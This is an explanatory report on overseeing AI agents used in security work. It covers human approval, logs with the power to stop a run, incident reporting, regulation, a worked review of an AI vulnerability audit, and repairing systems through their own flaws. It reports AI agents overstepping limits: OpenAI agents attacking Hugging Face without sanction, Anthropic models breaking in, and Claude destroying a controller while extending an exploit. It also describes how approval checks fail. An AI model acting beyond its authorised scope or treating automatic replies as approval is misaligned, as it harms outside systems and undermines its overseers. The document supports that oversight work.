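Human approval comes just before an action takes effect, so it can catch a mistake that the written scope did not cover. In Anthropic's scanning service, a person must review and approve every patch. At OpenAI, AI systems sort almost all security alerts before analysts see them and can trigger some limited responses, but people remain responsible for high-impact decisions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*.

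Requiring human approval can delay urgent fixes. Anthropic advises defenders to update internet-facing programs within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, and says that a two-week approval process for patches is "itself a security risk". It therefore favours automatic updates wherever the owner can accept the chance of an outage. During an attack, it recommends that AI collect evidence and take notes while people decide whether to disconnect systems. It also recommends deciding in advance who can authorise emergency measures and how quickly.

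It is reasonable to require a fresh decision when an agent proposes its own change to a live server, but not for a supplier's tested update.

There is little evidence that requiring human approval prevents harm. An approver can start clicking "yes" out of habit, especially when an agent asks hundreds of times a day. Agents can also mistake an automatic reply or another agent's message for approval. A safer design blocks the action until a named person releases it through a system that no agent can write to.

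### Logs with power to stop

Logs record what an agent does at every stage, but they protect outsiders only if someone reads them in time and can end the run. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May, and its agents still attacked Hugging Face in July. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, suggests that companies should be able to say whether they can spot an AI operating inside their network and whether they can shut it down fast.

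AISI came closest to a good answer. Its quick shutdown is encouraging evidence that the power to stop can work, but the alert came days after the first unsanctioned action.

Developers can also monitor how customers use their models. Anthropic generally requires members of its verification programme to let it keep records of their use, so that people can examine activity that its software flags. Security teams handle passwords and unfixed flaws, so the records may contain sensitive information that could leak. Anthropic exempts some organisations that already have an agreement that it won't keep their data. This protects their secrets but leaves Anthropic with less to examine if someone misuses an account.

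### Incident reporting

Publicly reporting an incident comes too late to protect the first victim, but it can help others. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to discover break-ins by its own models, which is the best evidence for prompt public reporting. Companies still have reasons to say little, because a report can embarrass them, lead to lawsuits or reveal something an attacker can use.

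The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it is uncertain how far the Act covers the kind of accident that caused the most concern in 2026.

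The United States has taken a voluntary approach. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor might have noticed that one OpenAI team's warnings never reached another. However, the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk its reputation.

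### A worked review

Suppose a university research group wants an AI agent to audit a free mail server program that hundreds of thousands of organisations run. It asks a review panel to approve five kinds of work, and the panel decides as follows:

| Request | Decision | Reason | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the source code | Allowed | The code is public, and the agent touches nobody's system | Project leader |
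| Make a trigger | Allowed on a disposable copy with no network connection | A crash there harms no one | Project leader |
| Build an exploit on a copy | Allowed for selected flaws, after a check of the isolation | An escaped agent or a leaked exploit could harm outsiders | Head of information security |
| Scan the internet for affected machines | Refused, but the agent may study an existing index | A new scan would touch machines whose owners have not agreed | Panel's chair |
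| Touch an affected machine | Refused for outsiders' machines, with one test allowed on the university's own server | Only the owner can accept the risk | Head of IT, as the owner's representative, and the panel's chair |

The panel allows an exploit only where it would change a decision, for example when the maintainers doubt that a flaw is serious. Before the agent starts, an engineer who did not build the test environment tries to reach the outside world from inside it. The group must store any finished exploit securely and delete it once the maintainers have checked their fix.

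A university research group may find it harder to get access to the model than to get the panel's permission. Exploit development requires Red Team Access or Daybreak Red. Anthropic's guidance for Red Team applicants covers testing firms, government teams and organisations' in-house attack teams, and a university group does not clearly fit any of these categories.

On scanning, the researchers object that an index may be out of date and that many servers hide their version. The panel replies that a rough count is enough to judge how urgent the flaw is. If the maintainers later need a more accurate count, they can ask a company that already scans the internet and knows how to handle complaints from server owners.

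The group's best argument for testing on a live server is that its own copies have standard settings, while real servers have filters and unusual configurations. The university owns a server that runs the same program, so its head of IT can permit a test there. He chooses a Sunday night, makes a backup and has an administrator watch who can disconnect the agent. The exploit is allowed to open only a dummy mailbox, because staff and students have not agreed to let an agent read their messages.

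The panel also requires a researcher to confirm each flaw before reporting it. Anthropic suggests that researchers check their understanding by closing the editor and explaining the bug from memory. Anyone who cannot do that does not understand the bug well enough to report it.

### Repairing a system through its own flaw

Help Net Security reports that, after the PHP flaws, OpenAI asked whether governments or operators should use a vulnerability to patch systems they own or are authorised to manage but can no longer log in to. Suppose a hospital takes over a clinic whose booking server runs a flawed version of PHP, and the clinic's only administrator has left without sharing the password. The hospital could use the flaw to get in and install the fix.

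There is a good case for allowing it. The hospital has authority over the server, so nobody is entering someone else's computer without permission. Attackers could use the same flaw at any time. The usual alternative is to disconnect the machine, which American agencies advised for PHP systems that their owners could not patch immediately. Disconnecting it is safer for the data, but patients may be unable to book appointments.

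However, someone who has lost a password looks exactly like an intruder, so proof of ownership has to come from outside the machine, such as from purchase records or the hosting company. An owner who can prove ownership to the hosting company, or who can physically reach the server, can often regain control without an exploit. This kind of repair is therefore probably needed less often than one would expect from the number of unpatched machines.

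The attempt could also go wrong. Exploits are less predictable than ordinary updates, and Claude destroyed Forescout's controller while extending an exploit that already worked. If the hospital lost access because an intruder changed the password, the repair might destroy evidence and leave the intruder inside. A repair tool built for thousands of owners would give attackers a reliable exploit if it leaked.

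Governments have already acted on computers without their owners' consent. In April 2021 the US Department of Justice announced that the FBI, with court approval, had removed hackers' access tools from hundreds of computers running Microsoft Exchange, a mail server program. The FBI sent the removal commands through the tools themselves and did not fix the underlying flaws. Unsupervised repair can be dangerous. In 2003 the Welchia worm, which spread through a Windows flaw and tried to install Microsoft's fix, generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks.

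An owner should be allowed to repair its own system this way as a last resort. The owner should first prove its authority to someone independent, rehearse the repair on a copy and make a backup if possible. A person should then approve the attempt on each machine. Operators who manage a system for someone else need a contract that lets them break in, since permission to install updates does not obviously include that.

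OpenAI also described a future in which software constantly scans the whole internet and either alerts the owners of vulnerable sites or patches the systems itself. Alerts would be useful even though the scanning touches live machines, provided the scans are harmless and owners can opt out. Automatic patching is much harder to justify, because it would remove the consent that makes the hospital's case acceptable, and one faulty repair could break thousands of systems before anyone noticed. If an owner never answers and the machine endangers others, a government could ask a court to approve a specific repair, as the FBI did before removing the hackers' tools.
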